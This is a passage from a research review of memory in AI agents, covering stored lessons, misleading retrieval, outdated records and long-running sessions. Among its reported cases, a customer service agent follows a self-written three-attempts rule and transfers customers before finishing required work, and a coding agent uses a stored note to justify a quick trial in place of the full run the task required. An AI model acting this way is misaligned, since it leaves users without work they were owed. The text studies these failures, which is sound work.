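The experiment covered ten models and three methods. ReasoningBank stores short strategies. SkillOpt keeps revising one skill document and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies alongside procedures for recurring kinds of task. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, customer service in a corrected version of Tau2, web browsing in WebArena, and shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store.

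After each update, the agent retried the task it had just failed. At intervals, the researchers also froze its store and tested it on a fixed set of new tasks. On WebArena, agents with ReasoningBank solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks on the retry, but most ended up no better on new tasks than they had been with an empty store. On the benchmark's copy of Reddit, the small model Qwen3.5-4B went from solving 7 of 27 tasks (25.9%) to solving 2 (7.4%). Some agents did improve, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, whose average score on shopping tasks rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

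Some of the successful retries were probably luck. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, and still has a 10% chance of solving it on the fifth attempt. The agents may therefore have repaired even fewer failures than the retry rates suggest.

### Four kinds of error in a lesson

Three annotators compared each failed attempt with the agent's explanation of it and the lesson it stored. They looked for four kinds of error, and one lesson could contain several:

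- False success: the agent stores something that contributed to the failure as good practice. One ALFWorld agent had 30 steps to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of them on drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps looking for the lamp. It then recorded its exhaustive search as a successful strategy.
- Wrong cause: the agent misses the real reason for the failure. One had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page and settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers". Its lesson was to confirm the page by checking the filters, although the filters had correctly shown that it was on a different page.
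- Dropped conditions: the agent turns a limited observation into a general rule. In WebShop, an agent must click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. One agent explained this correctly, but stored the rule that it must always click "Back to Search" on a results page. An agent that obeyed this could never open a product.
- Harmful instruction: the agent turns a mistaken judgement into a direct order that can make later tasks fail.

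The table gives the percentage of lessons with each error.

| Tasks | Model and method | False success | Wrong cause | Dropped conditions | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| Household | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
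| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| Customer service | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Shopping | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| Shopping | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
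| Shopping | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

In customer service, more than half of the lessons in ReasoningBank gave the wrong cause. With Qwen, Evo-Harness stored false successes less often than the other two methods, but it dropped conditions about as often, even though it provides a place to record the conditions under which each lesson may apply.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, made fewer errors than Qwen in 10 of the 12 comparisons with the same method. However, each model learned from its own failures, so the two were not explaining the same attempts. The customer service percentages are consistent with samples of only 37 to 47 lessons per row, so a single lesson would change a result by more than two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed, which matters because deciding whether an agent blamed the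 right cause can be a matter of judgement.

### How one rule failed two customers

A customer service agent stored one of the harmful instructions after failing to fix a phone problem. The instruction was to stop troubleshooting, summarise what it had checked and transfer the case to a human if a customer couldn't find a setting after three differently worded explanations. One failure is weak evidence for a limit of three, and the agent had also left out two repairs, which were to change the network mode and to switch data roaming.

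In a later case, a customer asked exactly which buttons to press for data roaming. The agent first made a reasonable plan to guide the customer through that step. It then cited the stored rule, counted more than three attempts and transferred the case without completing six required actions.

The rule did harm again when an agent told a customer to look in the phone's settings for "check_network_status", which was the name of an internal diagnostic, not a menu item. Later the customer couldn't find "run_speed_test" either. After eight or nine failed attempts, the agent noticed that it had been describing menu options that didn't exist. It still applied the rule and transferred the customer, even though its own bad instructions had created the situation that triggered the rule.

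Both cases counted as failures. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun them without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway. But the agent cited the rule in its written reasoning just before each transfer, which is stronger evidence that the rule misled it than a lower average score would be.

### Correct lessons can be too narrow

Zhao and colleagues found that removing wrong lessons did not fully solve the problem. They kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct, and tested five combinations of model, method and benchmark. In all five, the agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had originally failed, but in four they still did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons.

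The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task. A lesson can do harm if it leaves out the conditions under which it holds, because the agent may then apply it to the wrong tasks. It can also include so many details of the original task that it applies to almost no others. Checking lessons for errors addresses only the first problem.

With Qwen3.5-27B, learning from successful attempts led to larger gains on new tasks than learning from failures, and a mixture usually fell in between. Showing the agent the official verdicts on its failures, or giving it up to 20 extra turns to investigate them, helped less than learning from successes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows a complete sequence of actions that works, whereas even a well-understood failure shows only what to avoid.

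That is plausible, but the successes came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, and the failures from tasks it had never solved. The easier tasks may have been more like the new tasks that the model could solve. Giving an agent successful and failed attempts at the same tasks would separate the two explanations.

### Similar wording, different solution

Even a good record of a past task can mislead an agent that retrieves it for the wrong task. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks in web research, programming problems, software repair and office work. Useful experience always exists, because every test task shares at least one procedure with a training task, such as a way of searching or debugging, though none is a copy.

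Memento, one of the methods tested, stores whole cases, each with a task, a plan and an outcome. For a new task, it retrieves the past case with the closest task description. The table shows success rates on software repair with and without Memento, for three models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Nanobot.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.3% → 45.2% | 45.8% → 9.5% |
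| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.7% → 63.7% | 62.5% → 64.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.0% → 20.2% | 17.3% → 21.4% |

Over three runs, Qwen3.5-27B lost an average of 36.3 points in Nanobot, or about 20 of the 56 tasks, which is too much to be chance. Gao and colleagues blame surface similarity, because two tasks can have similar descriptions but need different solutions. For example, two bug reports may both describe a crash when saving a file, but one comes from a date format and the other from missing permissions.

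Surface similarity can't fully explain this loss, because the same model gained 2.9 points with Memento in OpenClaw, and both other models gained in Nanobot. Each combination stored its own attempts at the training tasks, so this agent may have collected unusually bad cases, or the retrieved plans may have disrupted how it submitted its repairs. Reading the failed runs would help to settle this. In the other seven combinations of harness and domain, Qwen3.5-27B gained an average of 2.5 points with Memento.

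*STRATA* (2026) reports a clearer case from ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. An agent using a memory method called Hermes had to find a living thing. It retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the task. The suggested repair links memories with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning and the procedure for the other. The average ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 89.8 with links placed by hand, and to 96.7 with links placed by a rule.

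The memory most similar to the current task isn't always the most useful. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) selects memories using both similarity and a score for how reliably each memory has helped on other tasks. On spatial reasoning questions, this lowered the average similarity of the retrieved memories from 0.792 to 0.698 but raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.8%.

Gao and colleagues also tested a set of reference skills, each with a description of when to use it and where it stops applying. One skill covers finding every rotation of a very long string of text. Its instructions are to use a fast matching algorithm when the string is long, and never to copy the whole string inside a loop. The reference skills improved results in all 24 combinations of model, harness and domain, whereas Memento lowered them in 7, ReasoningBank in 6 and GEPA in 4.

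Stating the conditions probably helped, but the reference skills had other advantages. A strong model wrote them with access to the training tasks' correct answers, and experts reviewed the doubtful cases when similar skills were merged. The benchmark's own labels then determined which skill each test task received. The results therefore show that the training tasks contained useful lessons, but not how much of the benefit came from stating the conditions.

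### What carried over between coding domains

Experience from another domain can help if it is general enough. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only memories from other benchmarks. An agent repairing a large software project, for example, might receive notes from programming contests or machine learning experiments. They tested the agents on 491 tasks from six coding benchmarks, with three memories per task.

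They stored the same experience in four formats, from the most concrete to the most abstract. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, with the task counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Memory format | What it contains | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 257 | 43.5% |
| Trajectory | Every command and its output | 262 | 43.8% |
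| Workflow | A reusable series of commands | 264 | 44.9% |
| Summary | What happened and why | 268 | 45.1% |
| Insight | General advice without file names or other details | 275 | 45.4% |

The most abstract format helped most. The headline gain of 3.7 points is the rise from 257 to 275 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. For a single attempt, the gain is 1.9 points. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points on the headline measure, and 2.0 and 1.2 points per attempt.

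The lessons that carried over between tasks were mostly good working habits. In one case, advice from a programming contest to write a small test for every fix helped the agent repair a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. GPT-5 sorted the cases in which memory had turned a failure into a success. It attributed most of the benefit to habits such as inspecting the code before editing, checking the required output format and making small changes, and only 5.5% to specific algorithms.

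Concrete memories caused a different kind of failure. An agent with a stored workflow for writing an R file applied it to a C++ exercise and overwrote the existing files without checking their structure. Abstract advice could mislead too. One agent had a note about checking that all the necessary files exist before a long training run, and used it to justify a quick trial instead of the full run the task required.

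The ranking of the formats is less reliable because the software didn't retrieve memories the same way for all of them. It found trajectories by comparing task descriptions, but for the other three formats the agent first wrote a short plan for solving the task, and the software looked for memories close to that plan. Some of the trajectories' disadvantage may therefore come from worse matches.

Kim and colleagues compared memories within the insight format. On three of the benchmarks, the success rate was 53.4% with the 30% of insights least tied to their original task and 52.3% with the 30% most closely tied to it. This supports their view that abstraction itself helps, but the difference is small.

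The use of plans may also explain why Kim and colleagues' results appear to conflict with EvoAgentBench. In their experiment, simple similarity search worked best, with the agent solving 63.0% of tasks on three benchmarks at least once. The figure was 59.8% when a model chose the most helpful of 20 candidates, and 60.8% when it rewrote the memories for the new task. A plan describes how the agent intends to solve the task, so a search based on plans comes closer to comparing solutions than Memento's search, which compares task descriptions.

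### Successful memories with outdated commands

In the previous experiments, the retrieved memory often came from a different problem. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even a record of a successful attempt at a relevant task can severely harm an agent's performance. They tested agents on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with a store of 252 successful attempts. The stored attempts used an older set of commands, some of which no longer matched the simulation.

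| Memory in the prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full records, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records, old commands rewritten | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Only the list of actions | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| Li and colleagues' full method (MATE) | 81.3% | 93.3% |

Cutting the records from about 15,000 tokens to 2,000 hardly helped the smaller model, so length was not its main problem. Rewriting 19 of the 877 action lines raised its success rate by 62 points. Those few lines may have mattered so much because they contained commands that many tasks need, such as the one for putting an object down, but Li and colleagues don't break down the effect by command.

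MATE rewrites the commands, removes old instructions and shortens the records, using fixed rules instead of another call to a model. Most of its improvement over full records came from undoing the harm those records caused. Compared with no memory, MATE gained 9.0 points with the smaller model and 6.0 with the larger one, but only the 6.0-point gain was statistically significant. Someone has to supply the list of old and new commands, because MATE can't interpret commands that aren't on it.

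When the memories came from the current version of the simulation, full records no longer misled the smaller model. Its success rate rose from 72.4% without memory to 79.9% with full records and 76.9% with MATE. The old records had left out which version of the commands they applied to, a special case of the outdated facts in the database stream. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar error in a computer game. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the direction of a control over to a level that reversed it.

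### When a stated condition is not enough

The obvious remedy is to store each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. In a preliminary experiment, Tang, Gao and colleagues (*When Should Agents Remember?*, 2026) tested lessons on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent could already solve. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on the last two kinds of task. Narrowing some of the harmful lessons reduced the harm and kept their benefits.

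But a lesson with a precise condition can still mislead. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) let four agent systems learn from scientific data tasks, then tested them on 20 new modelling tasks. One system had chosen overly complex models during learning, so it stored a sensible safeguard, which was to submit the simplest model when several performed equally well in validation to within one standard error.

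A later task asked the agent to estimate the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air during one year from that year's weather. The agent had only three earlier years for validation, so the standard error was large and very different models counted as nearly equal. In two of three runs, it submitted the simplest model, a historical average for each month and time of day that ignored the weather. In the third, it mixed that average with a weather-based model. All three runs scored below every run that the same system made before it had learned anything.

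The rule's written condition was met, but there was too little data for a near-tie to mean that the models were about equally good. The rule depended on an unwritten assumption that there would be enough. An agent is unlikely to write down an assumption that has been true in every task so far.

In the same experiment, a lesson from chemistry tasks helped another system with physics. The system had stored the rule that validation should imitate the final test. This did not change its average chemistry score, but raised its physics score from 0.505 to 0.541, mainly through two tasks that required predictions beyond the observed range. Across all four systems, half of the 24 learned states did worse overall than the starting state.

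*COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a direct test for missing conditions. The test includes 60 pairs of tasks that look alike, but a correction learned on the first is wrong for the second because a requirement has changed. A memory counts as harmful only if the agent acts on it and the result gets worse. Retrieval alone does not count, because the agent may ignore the memory or a filter may remove it.

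### Raw records or general advice

Kim and colleagues found that general advice carried over best, but when Zhang and colleagues experimented with rewritten lessons, they found that raw records usually did as well or better. On travel planning, Li and colleagues also got their best results with full records. Their larger model produced a valid plan in 0.3% of cases without memory, 6.4% with MATE and 11.3% with full records. Full records probably did best because a long plan depends on details that a shortened record leaves out.

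Much of this disagreement comes from how much the recorded tasks differed from the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues mostly took their records from the same environment as the test, where file names, commands and object locations are likely to be useful again. Kim and colleagues deliberately took theirs from other benchmarks, so these details were at best irrelevant to the test. Even a small difference can make records harmful, as happened with the old ALFWorld records, which covered the same chores but used a few different commands.

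How an agent writes its general lessons also affects its accuracy. On Zhang and colleagues' grid puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons and 50.0% when it could only add new ones. When it also couldn't see its earlier lessons while writing, its accuracy rose to 70.0%, close to the 76.6% it reached with raw records. This suggests that a bad early lesson distorts the ones the agent writes later.

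Agents also wrote overly broad lessons when they drew on several tasks at once. On a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared lessons drawn from all the tasks so far with lessons drawn from the current task alone. Using all the tasks led to a final score 203 points lower, and overgeneral lessons accumulated about five times as fast. An agent may therefore lose track of when a lesson applies while merging experience from different tasks, before it retrieves any lessons.

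EvoAgentBench allows a comparison of the two formats within the same domains. Over all 24 combinations, ReasoningBank's general strategies gained an average of 2.2 points, while Memento's raw cases lost 0.5. Excluding the one combination with a 36-point loss, the average gains are 2.0 and 1.1 points, so the results don't strongly favor either format. None of these studies compared raw records with general advice at several degrees of task similarity while retrieving both in the same way, so the effect of format alone is still unclear.

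## What changes as the stream gets longer: growing memory stores and sessions that never reset

The streams in AgentStream stopped after 300 tasks and those in Continual-ARC after 200 puzzle instances. A busy customer service agent could pass both totals within a week. As its stream grows, the agent can run short of space to store memory entries, room to show them to the model, and the effort needed to keep them correct.

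### Space, room in the prompt and upkeep

Storage space is rarely a problem. One experiment in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) used a software company's archive of about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. At about four characters per token, the archive takes up less than two gigabytes.

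Prompt space is much scarcer. Claude Code keeps its own notes in an automatic memory, but at the start of a session the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file. The agent has to open anything else itself. In AgentStream's mixed stream, the ACE playbook that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew by about four lines per task, to 1,251 lines. At that rate, an agent would fill 200 lines after about 48 tasks, and by task 300 the harness would load only 16% of what it had written. Raising the limit has a drawback too, because the model follows long instruction files less closely, according to Claude Code's documentation.

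An agent can avoid choosing entries by keeping its whole history in the context window, but then the cost grows with the square of the stream's length. If each task adds h tokens and the model reads all the earlier ones once per task, the total after n tasks is:

tokens read = h × n(n − 1) / 2

In Bajaj's database test, the history reached 95,000 tokens after 174 questions, or about 546 tokens per question. By this formula, the model reads 8.2 million tokens of history over those 174 questions and 273 million over 1,000. The number of tokens read grows 33-fold while the number of questions grows less than sixfold. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't change how it grows.

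Maintaining the memory store also takes more work as it grows if the agent checks every new entry against every old one, because 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs. Most memory systems avoid this by comparing a new entry only with the most similar old ones, but they may miss some contradictions.

A stricter check is to test each change on other tasks before accepting it, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did with prompt revisions. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the same with a separate set of tasks in a system called Recuris. If that set had 50 tasks and the system proposed an edit after every tenth task, a stream of 1,000 tasks would need 5,000 extra test runs. Recuris raised success rates in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 32.2 points on the tasks with the most steps. That gain was measured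 within individual tasks, so it doesn't show that the benefit lasts over a long series of them.

Researchers have also studied upkeep less. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers that found researchers focus more on collecting and retrieving entries than on governing or discarding them.

### What two models wrote down while playing Pokémon

Anthropic's researchers had several of their models play Pokémon Red, each with a folder for notes. They compared the folders of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and the much newer Claude Fable 5 after about 10,000 steps each.

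Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. It ended up with 413 files in 225 folders and only one badge, the game's measure of progress. The records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time reading and reorganising them. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

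Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Its files left out anything the screen already showed, such as the player's money and position. One file, loaded as a dashboard, held Fable 5's current goal, its plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the memory. The others held routes and tested strategies.

An earlier Anthropic comparison makes it less clear that a smaller memory works better. The blogger qingze describes it in passing in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*. The table combines the two comparisons, which may have used different versions of the game and the harness.

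| Model | Steps | Memory files | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | 14,000 | 31 | Stuck in the second town |
| Opus 4.6 | 14,000 | 10 | Three badges |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 10,000 | 413 | One badge |
| Fable 5 | about 10,000 | 10 | Four badges |

Sonnet 3.5 kept only 31 files and got almost nowhere, so a small store is clearly not enough to do well. The newer models are far better at the game overall, and the published accounts give no score for any of them without its notes. Giving Fable 5's folder to Sonnet 3.7, or wiping Fable 5's folder at intervals, would show how much the notes contributed. The 17 steps spent on filing are better evidence because they show directly how a large store can take time away from the task.

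Even Fable 5's notes contain a doubtful lesson. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded. It then saved a rule to change the rhythm after any three failures in a row. The success may well have been luck. If so, the rule is an example of the "wrong cause" error that Zhao and colleagues found in many stored lessons.

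### Which parts of the memory mattered

A second Anthropic experiment used the database stream from Continual Learning Bench. Each question started a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After answering, the model saw the correct answer and could write notes.

Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model whose notes mostly contained a rule, the evidence for it, and warnings about traps it had run into. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 wrote similar notes and, with memory, scored about as well as Opus 5. Without memory, they scored slightly higher than Opus 5, so memory helped them slightly less.

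Sonnet 4.6 also answered without reading its notes more than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 read them first nine times in ten. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read the folder first and then test its guesses, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). The instruction changed two things at once, so it isn't clear whether reading or testing made the difference.

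Other instructions made memory less useful. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents learn less from failures than from successes.

### When rewriting repairs notes and when it wears them down

A memory that the model keeps rewriting can start out useful and then get worse. In the grid-puzzle experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored much lower after ten rewriting passes than it did without memory. Small losses in each rewrite are enough to cause this over a long stream. If each rewrite keeps 97% of the useful details, 74% remain after ten rewrites and 5% after a hundred.

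Anthropic's results show that repeated revision can also improve a memory store. Between sessions, in a process the company calls "dreaming", the model compares its notes with the records of what happened, corrects mistakes and reorganises the rest.

The clearest case comes from Mt. Moon, a cave in Pokémon Red that the player enters in the west and leaves in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way ledge that drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude wrongly noted that a building near the entrance was on the eastern side. When it left the building, it therefore recorded that it had finished Mt. Moon, then walked the wrong way and fell off the ledge. It decided that it had fallen because it went too far west, and it left the false note uncorrected. It fell three times in all and never reached the next city.

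The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude found the mistake by checking the note against the session record, and with the corrected note it went through the cave and reached the city. This is only one case, and the researchers already knew the note was wrong. It shows that the process can find such an error, but not how often it does, or how often it damages a correct note.

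The experiment with the company archive comes closer to a curve. Over as many as 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents wrote, corrected and merged linked pages about the archive, which Anthropic calls a wiki. The researchers tested the result on the same 25 questions at different stages:

| What the model could use | Share of grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
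| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki, lowest and highest | 54% and 61% |

More rounds of revision helped the wiki but did harm in the puzzle experiment. One likely reason is that the wiki's writers could check their claims against the original files in every session. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-5.4 had to build its new lessons partly on its old ones, and it did much better when it couldn't see the old ones while writing. To test this explanation, one could repeat the wiki experiment but remove the original files after the first few sessions.

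The wiki never beat plain search on its own, and building it took many tokens. With both available, the model used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, an invented figure, the company would need to ask 3,200 questions before the wiki saved as many tokens as it took to build. Better answers might make it worthwhile sooner. On 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required facts from several documents, the model met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. Where single documents contained the answers, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, it grew to 203 kilobytes instead of condensing the 115-kilobyte collection it covered.

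Several agents revising one store can also erase each other's work. In another task, agents wrote contract terms into a shared table at the same time, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Lorica reports that the brief covered all 57 after the agents were told to give each contract its own page, with one author and exact quotations. Claude came up with this instruction by studying failures, apparently on the same task, so the perfect score may not carry over to other contracts.

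### Sessions without a reset

In a persistent session, an agent can carry forward not only its notes but also the conversation, the files and the effects of earlier actions. *No Reset* (Romain Froger and colleagues, 2026), as described by Voss (2026) in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, tested such sessions by turning two benchmarks into series of tasks. The benchmarks were GAIA2, for general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, for difficult software repairs. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and errors built up.

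Froger and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on whole series of tasks, so that the agent faced the results of its earlier actions during training. This made it more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task without further training. Voss gives no figures for the size of the fall or the recovery.

The fall could have several causes, each calling for a different remedy. A long conversation can distract the model, a wrong belief can carry over from an earlier task, and a bad edit can leave the software broken for the next repair. Clearing the conversation while keeping the files, and then resetting the files while keeping the conversation, would help to separate these causes.

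Some evidence suggests that old text in the context is a large part of the problem. According to Voss, Anthropic reported a 29% improvement from clearing stale context and 39% from also adding a memory tool, though an editor's note marks these figures as unverified. Anthropic's *context management* does give the 39% figure for the combination. That figure comes from an internal test of complex, multi-step searches, so it applies to long tasks rather than long streams.

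*LongDS-Bench* (2026) examines the choice between keeping and clearing earlier work in data analysis, where an agent builds up code and intermediate results over many requests. Agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. *LongDS-Bench* interprets this as less exploration and checking, which would leave early errors uncorrected. The drop may also reflect efficiency, since an agent that has already cleaned a dataset doesn't need to clean it again.

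The researchers also reset the environment once partway through a run and compared accuracy on the later requests with that of a run without a reset. The reset helped where the run without one had done badly (0–30% correct) and hurt where it had done well (70–100%). The paper's explanation, a trade-off between recovery and continuity, is plausible, but luck would produce the same pattern.

Suppose every request has a 50% chance of success with or without a reset, and each task has ten requests after the reset point. By chance, some tasks will have three or fewer correct answers in the persistent run, and those tasks will average 26%. They will average 50% in the reset run, so the reset will seem to raise accuracy by 24 points. For tasks with seven or more correct answers in the persistent run, it will seem to lower accuracy by 24 points. Sorting the tasks by their results in a second persistent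 run, and still comparing the reset run with the first persistent run, would remove this effect.

Training on series of tasks has also helped robots. In *CRONOS* (2026), robots carried out four tasks in a row after either ordinary training or training without a reset after each task. Results on the first task were similar. On the second, a robot-control model called OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time with no-reset training and 26% with ordinary training. On the fourth, no-reset training nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate compared with ordinary training and nearly tripled that of another model, SpatialVLA.

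The gap can widen even if the training doesn't help more on later tasks. If a robot can only succeed at a task after completing the one before, a constant advantage compounds. Suppose two robots do equally well on the first task, then complete each later task 70% and 50% of the time when they completed the one before. The first robot is 1.4 times as likely as the second to complete the second task, and 2.7 times as likely to complete the fourth.

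### Whether the gain grows along the stream

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures the gain more directly. Five AI research agents worked on the same series of tasks twice, once keeping their state and once starting afresh on each task. When they kept their state, all five settled on a solution sooner on average, and four began from a better starting point. Several had a clear and lasting advantage on later tasks, but the effect varied greatly between types of task.

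Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best without stored state. Sonnet 4.6 gained a lot from it and nearly caught up, which fits the earlier evidence that the strongest models have less to gain.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses a much longer stream of realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from 89 occupations. Each task is a ladder of five levels, each an assignment in the same job, and the agent must pass one level to unlock the next. Later levels reuse tools, data, strategies, user preferences or professional rules from earlier ones. An evaluating agent checks the work against 16,125 criteria. The models' weights stay frozen, but the harness keeps its state across all 120 ladders.

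The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. The paper takes this as a sign that sustained learning is difficult for today's agents. But these scores combine learning with general ability, and the locked levels make them look worse than the agent's work on each assignment. If an agent passes every level it reaches with probability p, it clears this share of all levels:

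(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

With p = 0.76, that is 47.3%, and the agent completes p⁵ = 25.4% of the ladders. Both figures are close to the published ones, so an agent that passed about three quarters of the assignments it was given, and never got better or worse, would get nearly the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.2% corresponds to a pass rate of about 65% per level.

Researchers therefore can't tell from the overall score whether the agent learned anything. If later levels are harder, a constant pass rate would be a sign of learning. The benchmark lets a test start at any level with the necessary files supplied, so researchers could give the same level to an agent that has experience from earlier levels and to one that doesn't.

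The locked levels also shorten the stream. The best system passed 286 levels and failed one in each of the 92 ladders it didn't finish, so it attempted 378. Weaker systems fail earlier, which gives them less experience to learn from.

Few other experiments have gone beyond a few hundred separate tasks. The skill-library agents of Yu, Yuan and colleagues worked through 1,500 mathematics problems, but their library could hold only 30 skills, so the experiment didn't test a store that keeps growing. The Pokémon runs lasted 10,000 steps but stayed within a single game. Researchers have tested search over hundreds of thousands of files, but these were a company's existing documents. They have done little to measure how accurately agents retrieve from thousands of their own lessons, or how much work it takes to keep those lessons correct.

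### Agents in real use

Evidence from deployed agents is thin, and some of it points to stores that are too small. Claude Code Docs' *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory, instructions the user writes and notes the agent saves automatically. The developer rulestack, in *Auto memory on 21 projects*, checked the automatic notes and found none in 17 of the projects. The agent keeps a separate store for each repository, so it had learned the same fix separately in three of them. This separation does protect each project from misleading notes saved in another.

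*Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a live app in which a feature failed one evening, partly because a database query lacked a small conversion to text. Meiklejohn added the conversion. Twelve hours later, Claude wrote a companion feature with the same bug and, in the same change, removed Meiklejohn's fix from the original code. The agent could see the corrected line, but the line didn't show why the conversion was needed.

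These are two developers' accounts of one product, and neither tracks an agent's success rate over time. Meanwhile, companies are preparing agents for longer streams. Anthropic introduced dreaming to customers as a research preview in a product talk, *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). The agent would keep working across sessions and set itself new tasks until the user put it to sleep.

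## Designing a test that detects these failures: AgentCL and a worked protocol

A test of an agent's memory needs a stream of tasks in which memory can both help and harm, but many existing streams allow only one of the two.

### Streams built so that experience can help

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building a stream from coding, research and reasoning tasks. In a compositional stream, an earlier task produces something that a later one needs, such as part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow. A naive stream doesn't guarantee that later tasks can use anything from earlier ones.

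In the coding tasks, a harder problem builds on an easier one. For example, an agent might first write a function that checks whether a date is valid, and later a program that removes every record with an invalid date. If the agent kept the function, it has already done half the work for the later program.

Shu and colleagues score agents on a first pass through the stream, a second pass through it, and held-out tasks. The first pass tests plasticity, since memory can raise the score only if the agent uses what it has just learned. The second pass helps test stability, because by then memory is full of later material that may crowd out what the early tasks need. However, an agent that has only stored the answer to a repeated task can look as if it has retained a skill. The held-out tasks test generalisation.

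The table gives first-pass accuracy on the coding tasks, taken from *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The stateless baseline is ReAct, a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, rather than a copy of each memory agent with its memory erased. MemProbe, Shu and colleagues' own design, stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable ones.

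| Memory design | Naive stream | Compositional stream |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| MemProbe | 43.1% | 66.7% |
| ExpRAG | 39.6% | 62.5% |
| ReMem | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| DC-RS | 35.4% | 48.6% |
| LangMem | 39.6% | 44.4% |
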